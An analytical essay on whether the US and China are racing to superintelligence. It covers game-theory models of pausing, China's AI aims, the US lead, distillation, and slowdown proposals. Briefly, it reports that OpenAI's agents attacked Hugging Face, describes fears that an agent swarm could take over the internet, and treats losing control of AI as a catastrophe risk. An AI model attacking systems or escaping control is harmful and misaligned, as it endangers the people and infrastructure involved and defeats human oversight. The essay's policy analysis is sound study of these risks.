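In this invented example, a sole winner gets 10, the loser gets −5, and each country gets 6 if both pause. Each country loses 100 in a catastrophe, whoever caused it. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so without a catastrophe each country's expected payoff is 2.5, the average of 10 and −5.

With a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe, the expected payoffs are:

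- Racing while the rival pauses: 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−100) = 4.5
- Pausing while the rival races: 0.95 × (−5) + 0.05 × (−100) = −9.75
- Racing while the rival races: 0.95 × 2.5 + 0.05 × (−100) = −2.625

The same method gives the other columns. In the last column, one racer creates a 5 per cent risk and two create a 15 per cent risk.

| | 1% risk | 5% risk | 5% with one racer, 15% with two |
|---|---|---|---|
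| **Both pause** | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| **You race, rival pauses** | 8.9 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| **You pause, rival races** | −5.95 | −9.75 | −9.75 |
| **Both race** | 1.475 | −2.625 | −12.875 |

With a 1 per cent risk, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. If the rival holds back, racing yields 8.9 instead of 6, and if the rival races, racing yields 1.475 instead of −5.95. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries race and get 1.475 each, although they would get 6 each if both held back.

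With a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe, the game is a stag hunt. Racing against a rival that pauses has a payoff of only 4.5, so a joint pause is stable if each country trusts the other to pause. But if one country races, the other does better by racing too (−2.625) than by pausing (−9.75), because pausing gives up its chance of winning without reducing the risk of catastrophe.

If a second racer raises the risk to 15 per cent, pausing is best whatever the rival does. A country that joins the race gets a payoff of −12.875, and one that stays out gets −9.75. The extra risk is plausible, because a lone racer can stop to test its system without being overtaken. Abraham and colleagues say their model would change if a second racer added to the danger. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) also finds that accumulating risks could create conditions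 for cooperation.

The prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt when the risk of catastrophe reaches about 3.6 per cent. Without that risk, racing alone is worth 4 more than pausing together. A catastrophe turns a win of 10 into a loss of 100, a difference of 110, so a risk of 4/110 cancels the gain. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong by a philosophy teacher, gives a similar rule for when a joint pause is worth nothing. The threshold is then 10 per cent if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad.

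The post was partly an answer to Hunter Ash, who argued that nuclear deterrence is a poor model for AI. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them, but building a dangerous superintelligence is the same act as using it. A country that had kept its promise would have nothing to retaliate with. Ash concluded that deterrence fails unless the risk of catastrophe is well above 50 per cent. According to the post, this would be true only if the harm from catastrophe were no greater than the benefit of winning.

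The post is also right that fear of losing never turns a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma, but that fear still raises the trust that a joint pause needs, as it did for states A and B. With a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe, a country in the worked example should pause only if it is at least 83 per cent sure that its rival will pause too. If losing were as bad as catastrophe, at −100, it would have to be 97 per cent sure. If losing stays at −5 and the risk rises to 10 per cent, it need only be 49 per cent sure. Aschenbrenner's objection that a treaty would be too easy to break is therefore still serious in a stag hunt, especially when the risk is only a little above the level that makes the game a stag hunt.

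Governments also make this choice repeatedly. Abraham and colleagues show that even in a prisoner's dilemma, two countries may keep to a slower pace for years if each threatens to accelerate permanently once the other does. But the threat works only while both countries expect the competition to continue, and in the paper's model, AGI ends the competition. So an agreement that relied on this threat would be weakest when AGI seemed close.

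### When self-interest favours a moratorium

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states, one of which may be ahead of the other. Each chooses once, to pause or to race. A racing state that wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control. A pausing state can still win later, and then it wins safely. If the winner keeps control, winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 (the loser does as well as the winner) to 1 (the winner takes everything). If the winner loses control, both states suffer a harm of *C*, which can be greater than 1. The variable *σ* measures uncertainty about the technology. When it is low, a state with even a small lead nearly always wins.

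A joint pause is stable if, for each state,

*C* ≥ (*W*/0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/*σ*)) × (the rival's chance of winning if both pause) − 1.

A pause is harder to sustain when the winner's advantage is larger or the rival is likely to win. For two equal states with *W* at 1 and *σ* at 0.1, a pause can hold only if losing control is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Below that ratio, both race. Between 1.6 and about 8.9, they are in a stag hunt, where each does best to pause only if the other does. Above 8.9, each does best to pause whatever the other does. If *W* falls to 0.7, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

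A joint pause is harder to sustain when one state has a lead. If the leader would win 88 per cent of the time when both states make the same choice, it has little to gain by racing, but the state behind has a lot to gain. In that case, when *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the other state races, an outcome that Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". A joint pause is stable only above 3.6, more than twice the threshold for equal states. If the model is right, it would be harder to persuade China than the United States to pause for as long as China is behind.

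The case for pausing alone depends on the generous assumption that a state can pause and still win. In the model, when one of two equal states pauses and the other races, the pausing state wins 18 per cent of the time, and wins safely, so its pause cuts the total risk of catastrophe from 15 to about 12 per cent. A state that had really stopped work would presumably never win, so its pause would not reduce the risk, and racing would always be the best reply to racing. The model also assumes that a pause removes all the danger, although researchers might not solve the control problem in the time it gave them.

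Roussel and colleagues list other limits of their model. Real governments can change course, choose something between racing and pausing, and disagree about the danger. They are also made up of people with their own interests, such as a president facing an election within four years. The work has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. The model is most useful for showing what a moratorium depends on, but it can't predict whether the two governments would accept one.

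### If leaders don't believe the risk

One sceptical government is enough to start a race. Suppose that in the worked example Washington believes the risk is 5 per cent and Beijing believes it is 1 per cent. Beijing races whatever Washington does, and Washington's best reply is to race as well. To avoid a race, each government has to believe in the danger and know that the other does too.

Katzke and Futerman assume that governments understand what superintelligence would mean. But a government could believe that superintelligence would give it a decisive weapon and still dismiss the danger of losing control of it, because decisive weapons are a familiar idea and no country has ever lost a war to its own invention. Rendall and colleagues themselves expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence until they have direct experience of it.

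They reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being unlikely. Viruses were hard to imagine before modern medicine, but biological warfare is now a real danger. Roussel and colleagues think attitudes are changing. More than 30,000 people signed a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and later that year 28 countries signed a declaration on the risks of AI at Bletchley Park in England. The LessWrong post adds that Amodei and Elon Musk have each put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent or more, and that Xi Jinping has mentioned loss of control in a speech.

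This evidence is stronger for scientists and company heads than for governments. Most of the official actions that Roussel and colleagues cite date from 2023 and 2024, before Trump returned to office and refused to put "brakes" on AI.

### Disputed probabilities

Nobody has a reliable way to measure the chance that people will lose control of a superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues base their 15 per cent figure on surveys in which the median estimate for human extinction was often around 5 per cent. Between 38 and 51 per cent of researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. These are opinions about a technology that doesn't exist yet. In the worked example, raising the chance from 1 to 5 per cent is enough to change the game, and reasonable people disagree by more than that.

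People usually reply that a very bad outcome deserves attention even if it is improbable. If catastrophe is worth −1,000 instead of −100, a joint pause becomes stable once the risk reaches 0.4 per cent. But the same reasoning applies to an enormous reward. A commenter on the LessWrong post noted that a leader might see superintelligence as the difference between dying of old age and living more or less forever. If winning is worth 50 instead of 10, a joint pause isn't stable until the risk reaches 29 per cent. Such a leader might still prefer to wait if a pause would only delay the reward, but older leaders have less time to wait.

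### More than two players

Two governments might trust each other and still fear a third, or a company that neither controls. A 2020 survey found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, and some of the people running them dismissed safety concerns. If any one developer can cause a disaster, the least cautious one decides for everyone, a problem Rendall and colleagues call the "unilateralist's curse". If five developers decided independently and each had a 90 per cent chance of holding back, the chance that all five would do so would be 59 per cent.

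For now, the relevant number is much smaller than 72, because frontier AI needs huge amounts of compute. If the United States and China both restrained the companies on their territory, few others could continue at the frontier. Rendall and colleagues warn that this won't last, since better algorithms will eventually let developers do the same work on widely available hardware. An agreement between the two countries could therefore gain time for safety research, but probably couldn't prevent superintelligence for good.

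Rendall and colleagues also think that a single country could make every project safer by finding a way to control advanced AI and publishing it. No country gains when a rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which help prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Sharing would help less if the control method made systems much slower or less capable, because the least cautious developers would then have a reason to leave it out.

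## The argument that China is not racing to superintelligence

Many specialists on Chinese technology doubt that China wants to build superintelligence, though people on both sides of the debate over racing usually assume it does. These specialists think Beijing mainly wants AI in factories, hospitals and government offices, and that the race to superintelligence is largely an American idea.

American officials talk as if there is a race. In clips that Brookings played in June 2026, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race", and Bessent wanted to keep the lead over China, which he said was "trailing substantially". *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, an essay on LessWrong, points out that people have used the phrase "AI race" for years without making clear whether they meant a race for world domination or ordinary economic competition.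 China is competing for markets and influence, but people dispute whether its government is trying to build superintelligence before the United States does.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, called the race "the most dangerous fiction" in the title of a 2025 paper. A false belief in a race is dangerous because it can start a real one. If the United States hurries to beat a rival that isn't racing, China may conclude that the Americans want a decisive weapon and start its own programme.

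Something similar happened with nuclear missiles. John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, then sped up the American build-up after he won. The Soviet Union actually had four intercontinental missiles at the time, according to Tristan Harris, who tells the story in *America and China Are Racing to Different AI Futures*, a December 2025 podcast episode from the Center for Humane Technology.

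### What China appears to want

Harris's guests were Selina Xu, a technology analyst, and Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment. Xu said China is trying to make a profit from AI, not to build AGI. She pointed out that AI Plus, China's main national plan for the technology, never mentions AGI. The plan promotes AI in manufacturing, science and public administration to make the economy more productive.

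Beijing sets national goals and judges local officials by how well they meet them. Sheehan said officials who want to subsidise an AI company are supposed to choose one whose product suits their area. The mayor of a car-making city, for instance, might get credit for putting robots on assembly lines but not for helping a distant laboratory train a larger model.

China also has practical reasons to prefer this kind of AI. Its population is shrinking and ageing, which Xu thinks is one of the main reasons for China's enthusiasm for industrial and humanoid robots. The American companies OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, grew out of a belief that AGI was coming and would quickly lead to superintelligence. Kyle Chan, the Brookings analyst, draws the same contrast in The New York Times' *China's Not the Problem. We Are* and says such different goals make it hard to call the competition a race.

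Sheehan thinks the most common American mistake is to imagine Xi Jinping personally directing Chinese AI. Companies, scholars and middle-ranking officials supply most of the ideas. When Beijing was preparing to regulate deepfakes, for example, the technology company Tencent published reports about the benefits of what it called "deep synthesis", and the regulation's title ended up using that term. Senior leaders can stop almost anything they notice and dislike, but they have no opinion on most technical questions.

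Alvin Graylin and Paul Triolo reach similar conclusions. Graylin stresses commercial rivalry among Chinese laboratories, while Triolo finds that the belief in a first-mover prize is held mainly in Washington. Both also oppose the chip controls, which are harder to justify if China isn't racing.

Even if China is not racing to superintelligence, it is still competing hard for the influence that good AI brings. NIPP, an American defence think tank, argues that China and the United States want different world orders and that AI is a means of shaping the one that emerges. It also says that Beijing uses every tool of state power to favour Chinese companies.

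### Whether anyone could win

Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn’t Real* that the competition with China "isn't a race and isn't worth running". These two claims need separate evidence, because China might badly want superintelligence even if nobody could gain a lasting advantage from it, and the United States might gain such an advantage even if China never pursued superintelligence.

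Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, writes about what racing would achieve, not about what China wants. According to a summary of her 2023 essay *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity*, one side can pull ahead and win a conventional arms race, but with advanced AI the winner may be the AI itself. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), she concedes that the companies are obviously hurrying and say they are racing, but argues that "going fast is not clearly good, even selfishly". Her argument would hold even if Beijing were hurrying as much as it could.

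The technology writer Dan Wang doubts that there is anything decisive to win. In a passage that the Lowy Institute quotes, he says the competition has no clear end point. He still wants the United States to compete hard by building more power plants, reviving manufacturing and getting companies to use AI well. He warns that otherwise China might do better once compute is no longer the main bottleneck.

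Policy depends on both whether China is seeking superintelligence and whether a decisive lead is possible. If China isn't seeking superintelligence but a decisive lead is possible, the United States has more time for safety work. However, someone who thinks like Aschenbrenner would still want to take the lead while nobody was contesting it, and China would have good reason to be afraid. If China is seeking superintelligence but no lead can be decisive, the United States doesn't need to come first, although it would still be in danger if China lost control of its system.

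### Kahl's uneven two-power world

Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under President Biden, thinks the rivalry is real but neither country is likely to win it outright. In his Foreign Affairs article *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), he predicts "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity". The United States would keep the best models and sell the most advanced AI services. China would spread slightly weaker but cheaper models around the world and lead in putting AI into machines, factories and infrastructure.

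In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Jim Mitre count at least five races. The United States and China compete to innovate, to bring AI into their national security agencies, to spread it through their economies and to shape the technology other countries use. The fifth is a race to the bottom, which Kahl thinks they should avoid. An advantage in one race doesn't automatically carry over to the others.

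He still wants the United States to compete. In *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025), a conversation with Christopher Chivvis, he worries that Chinese models will spread the Communist Party's values to other countries and notes that China has planted malware in American infrastructure for use in a possible war. But he thinks it would be reckless to base policy on the hope that competition will make the Chinese state collapse. He would rather prepare for a long rivalry and work with Beijing on the dangers both countries face.

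Kahl's prediction could hold even if China is interested in superintelligence, but it depends on a lead in frontier models having limited effects on the other races. If superintelligence could quickly design better robots and run the factories that make them, whoever won the race to innovate would win most of the other races too. The physical delays that protect nuclear forces from a sudden AI advantage also make this outcome less likely, though they don't rule it out.

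Recent estimates of the gap between the two countries fit his view fairly well. In November 2025 he put the best Chinese models about six months behind the American ones, and ChinaTalk later estimated six to seven months. The two estimates may not measure exactly the same thing, but they show no sign that the Americans were pulling away or that the Chinese were about to overtake them.

### What plans, chips and laboratories can show

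A published plan is good evidence of what a government has asked its officials to do. If AI Plus were a decoy, it would be an expensive one, because local governments across China spend substantial sums on it. But a secret programme wouldn't appear in a public plan, and Sheehan doesn't rule out that someone in a bunker in western China is slowly collecting chips for an enormous data centre.

Other Chinese documents are more ambitious than AI Plus. A 2017 national plan called for China to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In April 2023 the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, told officials to take seriously the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI". Neither document calls for superintelligence, but they are strong evidence that Beijing wants to do more than apply other people's inventions.

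Compute figures show what China is able to do. Kahl said in November 2025 that about 75 per cent of the world's high-end AI compute was in the United States or belonged to American cloud companies, and about 15 per cent was Chinese. His January article put American companies' share at roughly 70 per cent and Chinese companies' share at around 10 per cent. The best chips made in China were 60 to 70 per cent as good as those Nvidia was making in 2022.

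If five American companies divided the 75 per cent equally, each would have 15 per cent, as much as all of China. To give one laboratory as much compute as a leading American company, Beijing would have to take nearly all the chips away from everyone else. Sheehan argues that if the government were planning a Manhattan Project for AGI with so few chips, it would not be telling officials across the country to use AI in hospitals and factories.

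This is probably the best argument that China isn't racing, but a chip shortage could explain the same behaviour. A country that wanted superintelligence but couldn't get enough chips might well build efficient models and useful applications while it waited.

Beijing's response when more chips become available is a better test. Center for Humane Technology recorded its episode before 8 December 2025, when the Trump administration said it would let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 chip to China. Beijing then restricted purchases of the H200. If it were desperate to reach superintelligence first, it would probably have bought as many as it could. It might instead be protecting its own chip industry because it expects the competition to last for decades.

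Investment figures have similar limits as evidence. According to Sheehan, venture capital investment in China has fallen every year since 2021, and even AI companies are short of money. Xu said most of the funding had moved from training frontier models to applications. But DeepSeek grew out of a trading firm that can pay for its research, Tencent and Alibaba have large profits to draw on, and a secret state project wouldn't need private investors. Xu doubts that anyone could smuggle in enough chips for such a project without American intelligence or Nvidia noticing. That doubt is reasonable for Nvidia's chips but less so for Huawei's, which China makes itself.

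DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is the clearest evidence that Americans are not alone in believing in AGI. Sheehan says that Liang, much like Sam Altman, expects something like AGI, perhaps in the not too distant future, and thinks compute will be important in reaching it. His belief shows that at least one leading Chinese laboratory is aiming for AGI, but not that the government shares that aim or will fund it. Founders everywhere also have reason to sound ambitious when they recruit.

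Harris also found it suspicious that Chinese authorities had begun tracking the passports of DeepSeek's employees, as a government might do with nuclear scientists. The authorities may think the company is building something decisive, or they may just want to stop foreign competitors from hiring its engineers.

### Beijing's own words

Chinese officials consistently say that AI should not be a contest. In June 2026 the foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that AI should not be owned by major countries, still less be "dominated by contest and rivalry", according to Global Times' *AI should not be owned by major countries* (2026). In August her colleague Lin Jian objected to dividing countries into camps over AI and urged everyone to drop zero-sum thinking. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa reported that China had just founded its own World AI Cooperation Organization, and that Lin was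 responding to news that Washington planned to ask its partners not to join conflicting initiatives.

Beijing also blames the United States for the arms race in other weapons. A Chinese white paper on arms control from November 2025, which China Daily published, accuses "a certain country" of seeking "absolute strategic superiority" and so driving an arms race. But China also takes part in the arms race it denounces, with a nuclear modernisation that Kahl calls the most breathtaking of the contemporary era.

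Beijing's reaction to American calls for a slowdown was hostile but less clear than the headlines suggested. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei asked AI companies to improve their models more slowly, and Altman and Elon Musk said they agreed. Two days later the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026).

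Guo's wording is broader in Xinhua's Chinese report, where he objects to people who spread "threat narratives". That could mean warnings about China as well as about AI, and he may have meant both. The question he was answering also mentioned concerns that a Chinese advantage in AI could "pose grave danger" to the world, according to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*.

Guo was milder when he was asked about the slowdown again the next day. He said that AI was developing at "an incredible speed", that governments should promptly strengthen safeguards to keep it from getting out of control, and that no country or company could find effective solutions alone. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) doesn't report him accepting a slowdown or ruling one out.

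The state-run Global Times was harsher. It accused Amodei of trying to hold back Chinese AI and keep China out of global governance, and warned that excluding China would make a loss of control more likely. The accusation had some basis, because Amodei wants the United States to keep its lead and tighten controls on exports to China, as NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* explains. From Beijing's perspective, he was proposing that everyone slow down and that China stay behind. Beijing's objection is therefore little evidence of how it would respond to a limit that applied equally to both countries.

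Bloomberg reported in September that Chinese AI executives have generally not called for a slowdown either. Companies that are six months behind have less to gain from one, so we can't infer from this whether they are aiming for superintelligence.

Xi has stressed human control of AI. He urged safeguards at the White House in September while Trump resisted new curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). In Shenzhen on 19 November, he asked Trump to coordinate more closely against AI safety risks so that AI always stays under human control, Global Times reported. Trump rejected global AI regulation during the same trip, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

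Xi gives up very little by making such speeches. Even a government that was secretly racing would have good reason to make them, because they appeal to countries that worry about American dominance and might persuade the country in the lead to slow down. The speeches show which standards Beijing wants to be held to, and other governments can test its sincerity by asking for specific commitments.

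### How quickly Beijing could change course

Many Americans reply that China would race whatever the United States did. Those who make this argument more carefully accept that China isn't racing now but expect it to start as soon as its leaders see what the best AI can do.

Low interest in a weapon before it appears is a poor guide to what a government will do afterwards, as the Soviet atomic bomb shows. Stalin's government ran a small programme during the Second World War, made it a top priority within weeks of the American attack on Hiroshima in August 1945, and tested a bomb four years later.

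China could change direction faster in some ways. It already has capable laboratories, thousands of engineers and models within months of the frontier. Its leaders rarely interfere in technical decisions, but they could order companies to pool their chips if they thought the country's survival required it. The supply of chips would still limit their progress, and hospitals, factories and other companies would lose the use of any chips they handed over.

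Chinese views on at least one AI risk, unemployment, have already shifted within a couple of years. In early 2024 Sheehan asked Chinese and American policy experts to rank about eight risks, and the Chinese experts put unemployment second to last. By late 2025 he was hearing that it was a growing concern for the Chinese government, though he called his evidence partly anecdotal.

The alarm over Anthropic's Claude Mythos in the spring of 2026 could have been a smaller Hiroshima moment. If it had convinced Beijing that superintelligence was close and would be decisive, new priorities should have followed, but officials' statements since then show no sign of them. Mao's statement in June repeated familiar themes of openness.

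The strongest hint of a change is the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, which Chinese authorities released on 14 September. Mint, relaying Bloomberg, reports that it warns of larger and more sophisticated cyberattacks and of progress that could exceed human expectations and control. These warnings are consistent with a reaction to Mythos, but China had also issued the first two versions in September, in 2024 and 2025, so a third was probably due anyway. OpenAI's agents had also attacked Hugging Face in July, which gave every government another reason to worry about the same things.

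Mythos may have made Chinese officials more cautious, more ambitious or both, and we can't tell which from their public statements. If they have privately decided to race, we would probably see the first signs in who gets the chips. A laboratory that suddenly stopped publishing its research would be weaker evidence, because American companies became secretive for commercial reasons.

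## Whether the United States could slow down and keep its lead

Chinese models trail American ones by several months, and some people in the AI industry want to use that time for safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed "pacing", or deliberately slowing frontier AI development so that safety work and institutions can keep up. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

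Two developments persuaded him. He believes AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026 because it now helps build its successors, although Anthropic's measurements that September found no sustained doubling in the pace. The attack on Hugging Face also alarmed him, and he fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers.

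Under Amodei's plan, outside evaluators such as METR would first work inside each frontier company, with roughly the same access as employees, and check whether the company keeps its promises. Anthropic has committed to this without waiting for its competitors. Companies in democratic countries would also agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law makes that difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

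Democracies' lead over China limits how much they can slow down alone. In a passage that Qian quotes, Amodei warns that if they slow by more than their lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes him as fearing this because Chinese developers might lose control of their systems and, even if they didn't, China could dominate democracies militarily, for instance with AI-driven drones. Amodei therefore wants as large a lead as possible to give democracies "breathing room". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he would pursue this through restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised copying of models.

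Under Amodei's rule, if China keeps its present speed, the United States can delay its models by no more than the length of its lead. Suppose that lead is 6.5 months. If American companies stop completely, China draws level after 6.5 months. If they continue at half speed, China draws level after 13 months, but American models are still only 6.5 months later than they would have been. A one-year delay would require a longer lead or slower Chinese progress. If Chinese progress fell to three quarters of its present speed because there was less American work to copy, American companies could continue at half speed for 26 months, delaying their models by 13 months.

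### How far behind Chinese models are

Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to the Capabilities Index from Epoch AI, a research organisation. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

Other estimates depend heavily on the choice of tests. Håvard Tveit Ihle, of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, found a US lead of four to six months on tests with published questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret ones, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*, from June 2026. He thinks Chinese laboratories may be preparing their models for the published tests, possibly without meaning to. In May the US government had reported a lead similar to Ihle's larger estimate.

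The UK AI Security Institute estimated in July that leading Chinese open-weight models matched closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, that gap had been six to ten months, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. By late November, Tom's Hardware reported that the gap might widen to nine months because American companies had made their models harder to copy and the US government had restricted chip rentals.

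Comparing release dates also understates the American lead, because Anthropic and OpenAI often hold back their best models for months, while Chinese laboratories tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the lead to account for this. The measured gap also depends on the date of the comparison, because a laboratory looks closer to the frontier just after it releases a model than just before. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers to compare long-term trends, which shows whether the gap is growing but can hide a sudden jump.

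Global Times' *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* cites a gap that sounds much smaller, 2.7 per cent, from Stanford's 2026 AI Index. That figure comes from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. In March 2026 the best American model scored 1,503 and the best Chinese one 1,464, according to Heffernan's *United States vs China* (2026). On the usual scale for such ratings, a 39-point difference means that people prefer the American answer about 56 per cent of the time. The percentage gap means little, because adding 1,000 points to every score would shrink it to 1.6 per cent without changing any votes. Voters with everyday questions may also not notice the abilities that matter most for research or hacking.

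Six or seven months is a reasonable central estimate for released models, though the secret tests suggest the lead may be longer.

### How a follower keeps up

ChinaTalk describes Chinese laboratories as "drafting", like a cyclist who rides close behind another to avoid the wind. The best-known way to do this is distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, one.

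Developers at the frontier have no stronger model to copy. They rely increasingly on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many ways of solving a problem and is trained to favour the ones that work. American companies now spend more than half their computing resources on such techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. A follower can skip much of this search through distillation, which means training on a stronger model's solutions. In one experiment, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples written by its most powerful one, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent. DeepSeek owned both models, so the experiment shows that distillation works but not how much any company has gained by copying Claude.

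Anthropic reported in September that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. ChinaTalk attributes 151 million exchanges to Alibaba alone, in a campaign focused on software engineering and long tasks. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* reports that Moonshot denies distillation produced the gains in its Kimi K3 model, and DW reports that Beijing has called the accusations baseless. Anthropic has an interest in the dispute because it competes with the companies it accuses, but it can also observe the traffic to its models directly.

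Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect attempts to extract it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests this has cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. ChinaTalk gives several reasons to doubt that the improvement will last. Chinese middlemen resell access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. Researchers have also trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. When Claude writes software, most of its tools run on the customer's machine, so the customer can see each action. A Chinese laboratory can then run the code to check that it works and train on the result.

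Followers save money in other ways. They read published research, hear about promising methods through friends, and skip experiments the leader has shown to be useless. Suppliers charge frontier companies high prices for new datasets and training environments, then often sell them for much less a few months later. Spies may steal secrets or whole models, and smuggled or rented American chips supply some of the compute. Chinese laboratories also learn from each other. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* relays the view that DeepSeek openly releases a strong base model and other companies close most of the remaining gap with further training.

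Copying is less useful for overtaking a leader than for catching up. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. One reason was that ByteDance could keep closing the gap by copying Claude but would find it hard to get ahead that way, according to Chinese reporting in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*. If the United States slowed until China drew level, Chinese laboratories would have no leader to copy and would probably slow down too.

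### How far behind they would be on their own

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, tried to calculate how much China gains from distillation. The leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting compute the Chinese ones rent abroad. Past progress suggests that this advantage should give them a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that distillation shortens that lead by 6.5 months. ChinaTalk, which describes this work, suspects that distillation and other ways of following the American laboratories together shorten it slightly more. It concludes that China is about 6 to 7 months behind and would be about 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow.

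Saif Khan, a technology analyst in Washington, reached a similar result from a lower starting point. He estimates that the current gap, which Hindustan Times put at three to six months in October, could almost double without distillation.

These estimates are fragile because there is little evidence on how much distillation helps, and IFP relied partly on DeepSeek's experiments with its R1 model. Subtracting 6.5 months from 13 gives roughly the gap that Epoch measures. But the same gap could result if Chinese laboratories copied less and used their chips more efficiently, in which case they would lose less from an American slowdown. ChinaTalk finds this explanation unconvincing because laboratories with more chips can run more experiments and adopt the efficient methods that Chinese researchers publish.

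### If American companies used less compute

ChinaTalk examines how two kinds of American slowdown would affect Chinese AI. The first limits either the compute companies use for research or their use of AI to automate it. ChinaTalk expects the United States would lose a good part of its lead under these limits, but probably not all of it.

The reason is that each further step in ability requires several times as much compute, so a large cut in compute costs only a few months. Sixteen is two multiplied by itself four times. If a 16-fold advantage is worth 13 months, each halving of American compute costs about 3.25 months. The result also depends on whether Chinese companies would still gain 6.5 months by following or would continue to recover half of whatever lead the compute produced. This table extends IFP's figures on both assumptions:

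| American compute in use | Advantage over China | Lead if China could not follow | Lead if following gains China 6.5 months | Lead if following recovers half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16 to 1 | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 8 to 1 | 9.75 months | 3.25 months | 4.9 months |
| A quarter | 4 to 1 | 6.5 months | None | 3.25 months |

The United States could therefore give up half its compute and stay ahead, but giving up three quarters might eliminate its lead. The blogger Scott Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, from November 2025, that a tenfold advantage in compute was worth a lead of one to two years, and that safety rules would shorten that lead too little to matter. IFP's figures imply a lead of about 11 months for the same advantage, which leaves less room for error.

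The table is based on a constant relationship between compute and progress. If AI begins to accelerate its own development, a country that limits automated research while its rival doesn't could fall behind much faster than the table shows.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed limiting this kind of research. A company that built a significantly more capable model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve future models. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated the effect using a forecasting model from his organisation, the AI Futures Project. If the rule began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. If China kept its present speed,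 the two-month delay would use up about a third of a 6.5-month US lead, and the longer delay would use up about half to three quarters of it.

Anthropic has agreed to try a 14-day waiting period. Lifland estimates that keeping it throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively. Postponing a single large training run by six weeks while other research continued would delay them by only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates this delay.

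### If American companies released their models later

In ChinaTalk's other scenario, laboratories keep building at full speed but test new models for longer before releasing them. Suppose Chinese laboratories save about six months by learning from released American models. If American companies hold each model for six more months, Chinese laboratories have to wait six more months to learn from it. Products from both countries then arrive about six months later, and the gap between them hardly changes.

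This result holds only if Chinese laboratories lose about a month of progress for every month of American delay. They might lose much less. The table starts with a lead of 6.5 months in released models and, following ChinaTalk, assumes that American companies already hold their best models for two months before releasing them.

| Chinese progress lost because of a six-month delay | Lead in released models | Lead in the best models, including unreleased ones |
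|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 months | 8.5 months |
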